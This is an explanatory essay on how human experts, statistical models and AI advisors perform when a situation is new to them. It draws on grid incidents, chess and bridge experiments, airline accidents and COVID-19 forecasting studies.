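# Human judgment and AI advisors in unprecedented situations

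## What counts as an unprecedented situation, and how humans and AI are compared

A situation is unprecedented if it differs, in a way that matters to the decision, from everything in a person's experience or, for an AI, everything in its training data. An AI advisor is a system that gives a forecast, diagnosis or recommendation, which a person can accept or reject. When the situation is unprecedented for both, the person has to decide whose judgment to follow. Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical formulas since the 1950s, but mostly in familiar kinds of cases.

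Grid operators in the eastern United States faced an unfamiliar situation on 10 July 2024. A fault struck a 230-kilovolt transmission line and about 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly disconnected, a loss the operators had not anticipated, according to *Incident Review Large Load Loss* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The demand came from data centres, whose own protective equipment had cut them off. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, above the normal 60, and voltage rose to 1.07 times its nominal value, according to Power Magazine. The operators had to lower the voltage with no past case from which to judge how soon the load would return. They succeeded by switching out capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Most of the load remained disconnected for hours.

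An AI advisor in the control room would have had the same gap in its experience. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, but not of customers on this scale. A model trained on past disturbances would therefore have been trained mostly on examples of the opposite problem, in which frequency falls.

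The 2024 event was not unique for long. A similar event on 17 February 2025 involved about as much load, and PJM, the region's grid operator, has since reviewed a still larger one. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, compared the data centres to wind and solar plants, whose inverter settings had caused similar trouble. The 2024 event therefore had a close precedent, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

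### Four kinds of novelty

A situation can be unprecedented because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Firefighters know fire, and many know tall buildings. What they know about each part still holds, but the danger comes from how the parts interact.

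A familiar event can also come at an unfamiliar size or frequency. American agencies fight thousands of wildland fires a year, and Howitt and Leonard, emergency management scholars whose work LoBianco describes for the Harvard Kennedy School, regard even large ones as routine in important ways. But the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 went far beyond what the agencies had prepared for. In a case like this, people usually know the direction of the effects but not where the breaking points are, and a statistical model has to extrapolate beyond its data.

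Changed rules are probably the most treacherous kind of unprecedented situation, because nothing has to look unusual. Suppose a lender predicts defaults from repayment histories, and the government then suspends repayments by law. The formula's inputs look the same as they did last year, but they no longer predict default. People are prone here to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind so readily that they don't look for a better one.

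The last type of unprecedented situation involves a new kind of thing. Before nuclear reactors existed, for example, no town had had to decide whether to evacuate because of a reactor accident. Such a decision has no base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past), so people must rely on theory and analogy.

Real events mix these. The 2024 load loss combined an ordinary line fault with customers' ordinary protective settings, and its size was new to operators.

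Novelty depends on the judge's experience as well as on the kind of situation. A disease that an experienced physician has never seen may appear in dozens of the case reports a language model was trained on. A situation can also be familiar to people but new to a model. Kahneman and Klein recount a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. By going through particular incidents with the nurses, the researchers found cues that had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained only on that literature would have lacked some of those cues and might have taken others as signs that a baby was not infected.

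A case unlike those in a model's training data is called out-of-distribution. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they generally have to infer that a case is out-of-distribution, either because the event happened after the training data ended or because a test's designers kept its questions private. A model trained in 2023 could not have read about the July 2024 event, but one trained in 2026 may have read NERC's review of it.

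### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

Comparisons of people with machines usually start from a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, the facts go into a formula or table built from past cases, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, in which most of the judges were clinical psychologists and the outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

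Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Kahneman and Klein report that, of all 136 studies, 63 favoured formulas, 8 favoured clinicians, and 65 showed no difference. "Formulas beat experts" is therefore a loose summary, because formulas in these fields were rarely less accurate than clinicians but were no better in about half the studies.

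Much of the formula's advantage seems to come from consistency. In a 1970 study, Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments to model how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model was derived only from the clinician's own judgments, but it applied the clinician's policy the same way every time, which people fail to do.

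Goldberg's "new cases", however, were new patients of a familiar kind, and the research tradition as a whole likewise applies formulas to new people from familiar populations. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm include a body of similar cases and a low likelihood that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. An unprecedented situation meets neither condition, so Meehl's results do not automatically apply to it.

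Meehl himself supplied the standard argument for human judgment. In his example, a formula predicts with high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will rightly reject the prediction. The term "broken-leg case" has since meant a rare fact that a person can see, but that the formula doesn't include, and that makes the formula's prediction wrong. An override is a human decision to replace the machine's answer.

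The clinicians in Meehl's studies were free to look for "broken legs", the rare facts that should override a formula's prediction, and they had information that the formulas lacked. If they had often spotted real exceptions and otherwise predicted much as the formulas did, they should have been more accurate than the formulas. They weren't, so either such facts were scarce or the clinicians also saw them where there were none. We can't tell which from the totals.

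A more important limit here is that the broken-leg argument favours people when they have a precedent and the machine has none. A broken leg is new to the formula, but people know how it affects an evening out. When a situation is new to both, the argument gives people no obvious advantage, unless one accepts the stronger claim, made about new business ventures, that only humans can reason about what the data do not yet show. Language models also weaken the original contrast. Meehl's formula had a fixed list of variables and no place to enter a fracture, whereas anyone can type the fact into a language model, which may well predict the consequences. The comparison then depends on whether somebody noticed the fact and entered it.

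### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein wrote a joint article to determine when intuition works and when it fails. Kahneman had spent his career studying its failures, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals who used it successfully. Both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition: a cue in the situation brings back stored information, which supplies the answer. Klein's fire commanders usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed or dropped it only if it didn't. They could do this because they had more than ten years of real and imagined fires to draw on.

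If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine meet these conditions, but stock picking does not, even over a long career.

Nobody can have practised for an unprecedented situation, because nobody has had feedback on one. The situation may still be regular in itself. Data centres, for example, disconnect according to their settings, which are very regular. But people bring strong habits of recognising cues that proved reliable in the old environment, and they don't know whether those cues are valid in the new one. After a change of rules, the cues may point the wrong way or there may be no familiar pattern to recognise.

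Experts may still be able to recognize that an unprecedented situation is unusual. Klein stressed that real experts can tell when a case is anomalous, as when a physician sees that a set of symptoms fits no familiar category and starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Recognizing the anomaly is valuable because it prompts the expert to slow down, but it doesn't show whether the expert's next idea is right. Klein and Kahneman agreed that people have no inner signal that separates sound intuitions from faulty ones, and that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is.

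This problem is called poor calibration. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. When a well-calibrated forecaster makes statements with 80% confidence, about 80% of them turn out to be true. The concept applies to both people and models, and good calibration on familiar questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

Because human and AI judgment are both in doubt, a natural response is to combine them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, what a machine proposes. Kahneman and Klein wanted people to supervise algorithms so that someone would notice when conditions changed, but they conceded that operators become less vigilant once a machine is in charge. The most this arrangement can achieve depends on error correlation, the degree to which the person and the machine are wrong on the same cases.

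If a person and a machine each have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of cases on which both are wrong is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). When each errs on 10% of cases and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1%, so a perfect way of choosing between their answers would remove 90% of the errors either makes alone. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of cases. At a correlation of 1, they are always wrong together, so the second judge is useless as a check. An unprecedented situation may well increase the correlation, since a person and a model that have learned from the same textbooks can be misled by the same mistakes in them.

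### What a fair comparison must state

The meaning of a claim that an AI beat humans depends on several details, starting with which humans it was compared with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted every task, and the best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard, which no single person may meet on every task. If an AI were exactly as good as each of two experts, the better of their two attempts would still beat it two times in three, because the experts get two chances and the AI gets one.

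By contrast, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms. The same model could easily outperform the median adult and still fall short of the best specialist. Other comparisons use a panel, whose average answer tends to be better than its typical member's, or superforecasters, people whose measured record places them among the most accurate forecasters of world events.

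Researchers need to identify the model as exactly as the people they compare it with, including its version and the date of the test, because results go out of date within months. They also need to describe the harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it information and keeps its notes or memory. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system as people will use it, but admit that a model will then seem to grow more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, as a person would with a calculator. The same system can also give very different results when it repeats a task, so a single run is weak evidence.

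Burnell and colleagues ask for people and AI systems to be given the same instructions, response format and tools. They also ask for private test questions, since a model that has seen the answers is not facing anything new. *TasteVal* gave people and AI systems equal computing power and time, and the same AI model (Opus 4.8) to write their code. It did not allow the people to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Conditions that are equal on paper may still favour one side. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A person or a machine may have an ability but fail to show it because of how the task is set.

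Scoring is also difficult when the answer is a matter of judgment. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams wrote proposals with access to AI at different stages of the work. Human experts and ten language models rated the same proposals by the same rubric, and both panels found that access to AI helped. The timing of access made a difference of 0.59 standard deviations in the experts' ratings but almost none (−0.08) in the models' ratings, so the researchers would have missed this effect if they had used only AI judges. Most of the gap between the panels arose because the experts marked down the late-access proposals for weaker originality and fit, while the models did not.

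In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found that machine-learning researchers had no agreed framework for measuring human performance in comparisons with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. It also asks for a brief reason if the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's.

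Luck also makes it hard to compare advisors in unprecedented situations. A poor decision can turn out well by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed this way come to believe in their own skill. A single fault on one transmission line could never show which advisor was better. To find out, researchers need many cases, each new in its own way, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. Such collections are hard to keep usable because a published case may end up in the next model's training data.

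## Bridge players and airline pilots when the situation is new

Researchers can create a new situation by changing a task that people know well, then measure how much of an expert's advantage remains. This matters for comparisons with machines because the human judge is often an expert who has practiced on ordinary cases. The experiments and flights described here involved no AI, and the aircraft's automation followed fixed rules.

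### Bridge with changed rules

In a 1989 study, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only the surface of the game, such as the names of the suits. A deeper change affected who led each round. In ordinary bridge, the player who wins a round leads the next one, but under the new rule, whoever had played the lowest card led. This upset good players' plans, because they plan several rounds ahead based on who will have the lead.

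*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that deep changes to the game gave experts more trouble than novices, while changes to how the game looked gave novices more trouble. Novices have few long plans for a deep change to disrupt. But the experts still outperformed the novices in the altered game.

An expert can lose more than a novice when the rules change and still perform better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule change cuts an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert has lost four times as much but is still a much better partner. Anyone choosing an advisor should care about the scores after the change, and the bridge experts' scores were higher.

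Accounts of the study vary. Kilov (2021), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, cites a later chapter by the same two researchers for the claim that experts generally suffered more from any rule change. That claim leaves out the difference between surface and deep rules. Jennifer Wiley, in *Expertise as mental set*, describes the new version as having a different bidding procedure. In all three accounts, experts found some rule changes harder to adapt to than novices did.

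In a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues, accountants read about a new tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Wiley reports that experts were then less likely than novices to apply the law correctly. When the rules change, an expert who has claimed a deduction hundreds of times has to overcome a habit that a novice never formed.

Kilov collects other evidence that skill is narrow. Sims and Mayer found that highly skilled players of the video game Tetris were better than weaker players at mentally rotating Tetris shapes but not other shapes. Professional baseball hitters failed to hit pitches from the Olympic softball champion Jenny Finch, even though her ball was larger than a baseball and her pitches were much slower than those they usually face. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that skilled intuition works by recognising cues, since the hitters had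 learned to read a different throw.

Bilalić and colleagues object to drawing general conclusions from studies like these. They argue that a change of rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair defence of expertise, but it is little comfort to someone who needs advice when the rules change in real life, because the experts in the old game are usually the only ones available.

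### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Bilalić and colleagues preferred to test experts in their own game, using the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins had demonstrated this effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. One long method solved all five practice puzzles. A shorter method also worked on the next two, but more than 80% of people missed it. The puzzle after that could be solved only by the shorter method, and 64% of people failed it, compared with 5% of those who hadn't done the practice puzzles.

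The chess study used 34 players who ranked far above the average club player, because solving five puzzles doesn't make anyone an expert. The researchers showed them a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

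All six grandmasters found the three-move win, but only three of the six international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the three-move win found it. They already had the knowledge they needed, but the familiar solution had kept them from using it.

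To measure the loss, the researchers gave the second version, without the familiar solution, to 24 weaker players. They also ran a second experiment with different experts, more varied positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move. The table gives the share of players who found the best solution. The second experiment's figures are averages over four positions.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Familiar solution available? | First experiment | Second experiment |
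|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 5 | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 4 | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | 2 | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | 1 | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | 0 | No | 0% | 47% |

Masters who could see the familiar solution did about as well as Class B players who couldn't. The two groups' ratings differ by three standard deviations, or about 600 points on chess's Elo scale. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)) points per game, or about three points in a hundred games. On this one task, the familiar solution reduced masters to the level of players they would almost always beat.

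The three-standard-deviation figure is rough because some groups had only six or eight players. In the first experiment, candidate masters and Class C players both scored 0%, which would have hidden any difference between them. The second experiment avoided this problem, and the gap was about the same.

Other experts badly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 strong players and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters. Knowing the answer made the problem look easy, and it can do the same for anyone who reviews an expert's mistake afterwards.

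The players who failed had all tried to find something better after noticing smothered mate, but gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. The grandmasters found the shorter win in a median of seven. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet later tracked expert players' eye movements for *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010). They found that the first idea kept drawing players' attention to information that supported it, even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives. Telling an expert to consider other options may therefore help less than one would hope.

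The grandmasters might simply have known the three-move pattern better. To test this, the 2008 study's third experiment used 12 specialists in a single line of play. All of them knew its standard plan and a detail of the position that normally rules the plan out. The researchers then showed them a position that had this detail but also other changes that made the plan work anyway. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven did.

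Most of the players thought of the right plan but dismissed it. The best players disliked the alternatives too, so they examined the rejected plan more closely. The evidence is weak, with only 12 players, but this is the part of the chess research closest to an unprecedented situation, because the problem combined familiar features in a way that made a usually sound rule wrong.

In later chess experiments, all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was an outright blunder. A familiar answer is therefore most dangerous when it seems good enough to pass a quick check. Researchers have since used medical cases to look for the same fixation in language models.

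### The same emergency without warning

Unlike chess players, who can take their time, pilots may have only seconds to act. They train for emergencies, but they often know what is coming because regulators require standardised scenarios in their regular checks. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots can still use skills learned this way when an emergency comes as a surprise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their 2013 study.

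In one study, airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced the same emergencies both in the form they knew from training and without warning. The emergencies included an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

When the events came in their familiar form, the pilots responded much as they had been taught, and similarly to one another. When the events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower, varied more from pilot to pilot and were sometimes wrong. The pilots had just shown that they knew what to do, so ignorance can't explain the difference. They seem to have learned each response together with the cues that usually accompany the emergency. Without those cues, they first had to work out which emergency they were in.

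A simulator probably understates the problem, since pilots in one expect something to go wrong. The results suggest that less predictable practice would help. Simulator research since then has found that pilots who train with unpredictable and varied scenarios cope better with an unexpected event later.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The autopilot was flying, and the captain had left two copilots in the cockpit while he rested. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the accident that followed.

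Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 universal time, the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law. Normally, computers limit the pilot's commands so that the aircraft can't stall. Alternate law lacks this protection, so the pilots lost it at the same time as their speed readings.

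The copilots soon noticed that they had lost the speed readings. The procedure for this was to hold a nose angle and engine power known to give a safe speed, but they never began it. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and slowed down.

The original fault cleared after about a minute, when the speed readings recovered, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall. An automatic voice warned of the stall continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned the warning. The pilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. At one point he thought the aircraft was flying too fast, when it was far too slow, and tried to use the airbrakes. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not diagnose the stall either.

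The warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings from the angle sensors as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A crew that trusted the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

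AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators on the blocked probes and the "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The industry had seen blocked probes before, but the copilots had no experience of such an event and had never trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The pilot's actions look like an Einstellung effect. Pilots at the time practised recovering from an approaching stall mostly at low altitude, where they learned to apply full power and lose as little height as possible. At high altitude the engines have little spare power, so pilots have to lower the nose. This explanation is plausible, but the flight recorders could not capture what the pilot was thinking, and shock might explain much of the behaviour.

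### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, one of the four engines on an Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore with 469 people aboard. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013) traces the failure to a faulty oil pipe. Debris from the engine extensively damaged the aircraft's structure and systems.

This time the autopilot stayed on, and the captain used it to hold altitude and heading. The automatic engine power control had stopped working, so he reduced power by hand. The aircraft was damaged but stable, and the crew had time to think. Five pilots were in the cockpit because two senior captains were aboard for a routine check.

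The aircraft's monitoring system produced a long series of messages, each with a procedure for one failure. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through them. This system was the closest either flight had to an AI advisor, although it could only match each fault with a prepared response.

The crew followed most of the procedures. When the system called for them to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, they decided against it because they didn't know which parts of the fuel system were still intact. This was a broken-leg case, since the procedure didn't account for possible debris damage to the fuel system and the pilots could work out why that mattered.

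No pilot had practised landing an A380 with this combination of faults. The landing-distance software at first gave no result. The crew realised they had entered a wet runway when the runway was dry. After they corrected this, the software showed they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. Before beginning the approach, they also tested how the aircraft handled. ATSB reports that they completed the required actions and landed safely about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst.

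The Qantas crew had a stable aircraft, five pilots and plenty of time, while the Air France crew had an aircraft that needed careful handling at once and two pilots who had to understand the situation within a minute or so. We can't tell from these two flights how either crew would have done in the other's place, so they don't show that the Qantas crew was more flexible or the Air France crew more rigid.

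### Why famous rescues mislead

A rescue becomes famous when the danger is dramatic and the outcome is good. Crews that solve a problem without drama get little attention, and crews that fail appear in accident reports. Because a collection of famous rescues includes only successes, it can't show how often people succeed.

The bias can make people look either better or worse than they are. Suppose 1,000 crews meet a serious and unfamiliar failure. 970 resolve it without anyone outside the industry hearing of it, ten become famous for a rescue, and 20 crash. The true success rate is 98%. Someone who reads only about the rescues would put it at 100%, while someone who reads about both the rescues and the crashes would put it at 33%, or ten successes in 30 cases.

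Finding the true rate requires counting all such failures, including the ones nobody remembers. BEA took a small step toward this when it examined 13 other A330 and A340 flights that had lost reliable speed readings in cruise, none of which crashed. This shows that the blocked probes alone did not make the crash of Air France 447 inevitable. We can't conclude that crews survive 13 times in 14, because the investigators could only study flights for which they had enough information. The 13 flights are also weaker evidence of skill than they may seem, since the readings usually come back and a crew that changes very little will probably be safe.

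The record is distorted for machines as well. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected when the speed readings conflicted, so the mistakes that followed counted against the pilots. An automatic system that hands its hardest cases to people will look reliable, while the people will look worse than they would if they also handled the easy ones. On Qantas 32, the crew landed the aircraft and no automatic system tried to, so nobody knows whether a machine would have failed.

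### What separates adaptive experts from rigid ones

In chess, the most expert players were the most adaptable. A higher rating predicted success in all three experiments, but time spent looking for a better move did not. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that flexibility comes from knowledge, because stronger players have seen more patterns and can tell similar positions apart.

In the bridge and accounting studies, by contrast, expertise made it harder to adapt. The difference may be whether the experts' knowledge still held. The rules of chess never changed, so what the grandmasters knew remained true, and knowing more helped. Bridge players and accountants had to stop using knowledge that had become false. The most experienced person is therefore probably the best human advisor when a new situation combines familiar parts. Experience helps less when the rules have changed, and a novice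 who has read the new rules may do better.

The adaptive experts also looked beyond their first idea when checking their conclusions. When no other plan looked good, the grandmasters returned to one they had rejected. The Qantas crew questioned both the fuel procedure and the numbers they had typed into the landing software. The Air France crew had contrary evidence, including a stall warning and rapidly falling altitude, but did not use it to question what they were doing. This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, so the flights can only illustrate it.

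Expertise may not inevitably make people rigid. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane proposes that rigidity depends on the expert's working environment and focus of attention as well as on experience. This is a theory rather than a measurement, but it fits the finding that pilots benefit from unpredictable practice.

What experts do before an emergency also affects how well they handle it. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Whether they keep the thinking skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot who has followed the flight closely already knows where the aircraft is and what it was doing,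 instead of having to work that out during the emergency.

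## Experts, lay people and statistical models in the first waves of COVID-19

COVID-19 allowed a closer comparison of people with machines than the two flights did, because people and models forecast the same quantities for the same dates, and researchers could later check both against the outcomes. Forecasters knew about epidemics, but this virus was new to them, and they had never seen governments close so much of public life to stop an epidemic.

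The models in these comparisons were epidemiological and statistical, not language models. An epidemiological model calculates how an infection spreads from assumptions such as how many people each infected person infects. A statistical model extends patterns in past figures. Many predictive models in everyday use became unreliable in 2020 as behaviour changed, but the forecasting models here received new data every week.

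### Experts and the public in April 2020

The first comparison involved only people. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, with 19 epidemiologists among them. Participants answered four questions about how the pandemic would stand at the end of the year, and for each gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

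| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

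If the participants had been well calibrated, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome. Neither group came near that, but the experts did much better than the public. Skill with numbers doesn't explain the gap, since the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test gave ranges that contained the outcome only 10% to 27% of the time.

The public were less well informed than their forecast of total deaths suggests. That forecast was not much worse than the experts', because two errors partly cancelled out. The public's median estimate of infections was about 25 times too low, while their median estimate of British deaths per 1,000 infections was more than three times too high.

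Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the last two questions because they had seen early estimates of the fatality rate. If so, their success shows knowledge that is useful in an advisor rather than foresight. The results also call for caution because the researchers recruited the experts through social media, and because three of the four outcomes are themselves estimates based on a fatality rate calculated by Imperial College London. The researchers also asked for a single figure before the range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

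Other early surveys found similar errors. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, health workers and the public both underestimated the pandemic, though health workers did so by less. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) pooled forecasts from specialists in disease modelling when few computer models made public predictions. In mid-March 2020, 18 of these specialists forecast the number of American cases by 29 March. According to Recchia and colleagues, the specialists' pooled 80% range ended at 81,500, but the count reached 139,061. The same group's range for American deaths in 2020 did contain the final figure of about 380,000, because it extended to 1.2 million.

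Experts' forecasts were too low for COVID-19, but in the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, experts predicted more deaths than occurred. Doubling every expert forecast would therefore not have been a reliable remedy. In both outbreaks, experts gave ranges that were too narrow.

### A human crowd against models in Germany and Poland

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers every week from October 2020 to March 2021 to forecast reported cases and deaths in both countries one to four weeks ahead. They averaged these into a crowd forecast and compared it with two epidemiological models of their own and with an ensemble, the median forecast of about five models from other teams.

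Each forecast consisted of a central estimate and 11 ranges around it, from narrow to wide. The researchers used the weighted interval score, on which lower is better. If a forecaster gives a range a probability *α* of missing the outcome, that range costs

(*α*/2) × width of the range + distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

The score is a weighted average of these penalties and the error of the central estimate. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range runs from 10,000 to 14,000 cases. Here *α* is 0.1, so the penalty is 200 if the outcome falls inside the range and 1,200 if there are 15,000 cases. A wider range, from 9,000 to 16,000, would have a penalty of 350 in either case.

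The crowd predicted cases better than the ensemble, but deaths worse, at every distance from one to four weeks ahead. At two weeks, the crowd's score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases and 26% worse for deaths.

The crowd was very small. Thirty-two people took part, but a typical forecast drew on six, and most participants dropped out after one attempt. Only two people forecast every week, and both were study authors. The researchers recruited mostly among colleagues at a centre for modelling infectious diseases, so the participants were not ordinary members of the public. They were also free to consult models, so the crowd's forecasts were not purely human judgment.

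### Why people did better on cases and models on deaths

Case numbers depend on what people and governments are about to do. In November 2020, Germany entered a partial lockdown and then tightened its criteria for testing. Both changes would lower reported cases, and anyone who followed the news could know about them before they showed in the figures. The researchers' main model for cases assumed that each infected person would keep infecting as many others as before, so it extended October's growth and badly overestimated cases. The crowd adjusted to the new trend fastest and the ensemble slowest.

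For this model, the lockdown was a broken-leg case. A modeller could have added the lockdown by hand, but would have had to guess the size of its effect from little evidence beyond the spring of 2020. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers the first ten weeks of the same collaboration, focuses on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because changes in restrictions affect these less.

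This explanation is plausible but unproven. Bosse and colleagues say only that the forecasters were "possibly aware" of the lockdown. Even if they were, both they and the models predicted further growth in Germany until after cases had peaked. The forecasters' advantage was that they corrected the mistake sooner.

Forecasting deaths is a different kind of problem, because most of the people who will die in the next two weeks have already tested positive. A forecaster has to multiply each recent week's cases by the share who die, then spread those deaths over the usual delay between a positive test and death. A computer does this easily, while people have to estimate it by eye. The crowd consistently predicted too many deaths.

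Using case data helped the models predict deaths. Of the researchers' own two models, one calculated deaths from earlier cases and scored 1.22 relative to the ensemble, about level with the crowd. The other extended the trend in deaths without using case data and scored 1.79. Combining several models also helped, since neither of these single models matched the ensemble.

The crowd's worst fault was overconfidence. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead. Four weeks ahead, this fell to 38%, because the forecasters hardly widened their ranges at longer horizons. The model that overshot in November had a larger average error, but its ranges widened quickly and reflected its uncertainty more accurately. Someone planning hospital beds might reasonably have taken the central estimate from the crowd and the width of the range from the model.

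### The pattern did not clearly repeat

The same group ran a larger trial in the United Kingdom from May to August 2021, with 90 participants and small prizes. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, scored the results in two ways. The first used absolute errors, as before, so the weeks with the most cases dominated the score. The second took logarithms first, so a forecast of half the outcome received about the same penalty whether cases were low or high. The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to the combined models, whose score is set to 1.00.

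| Forecast | Germany and Poland, absolute | UK, absolute | UK, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, by the crowd | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Deaths, by the crowd | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cases, by people through a model | – | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Deaths, by people through a model | – | 2.10 | 1.98 |

In Britain, the crowd and the models did about equally well on cases, and which came out ahead depended on the scoring method. The crowd did slightly better than the models on deaths, the reverse of the earlier result. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) summarises both studies as showing that people did better on cases and worse on deaths. The British figures don't support such a simple rule, but 13 weeks of forecasts are too few to refute it.

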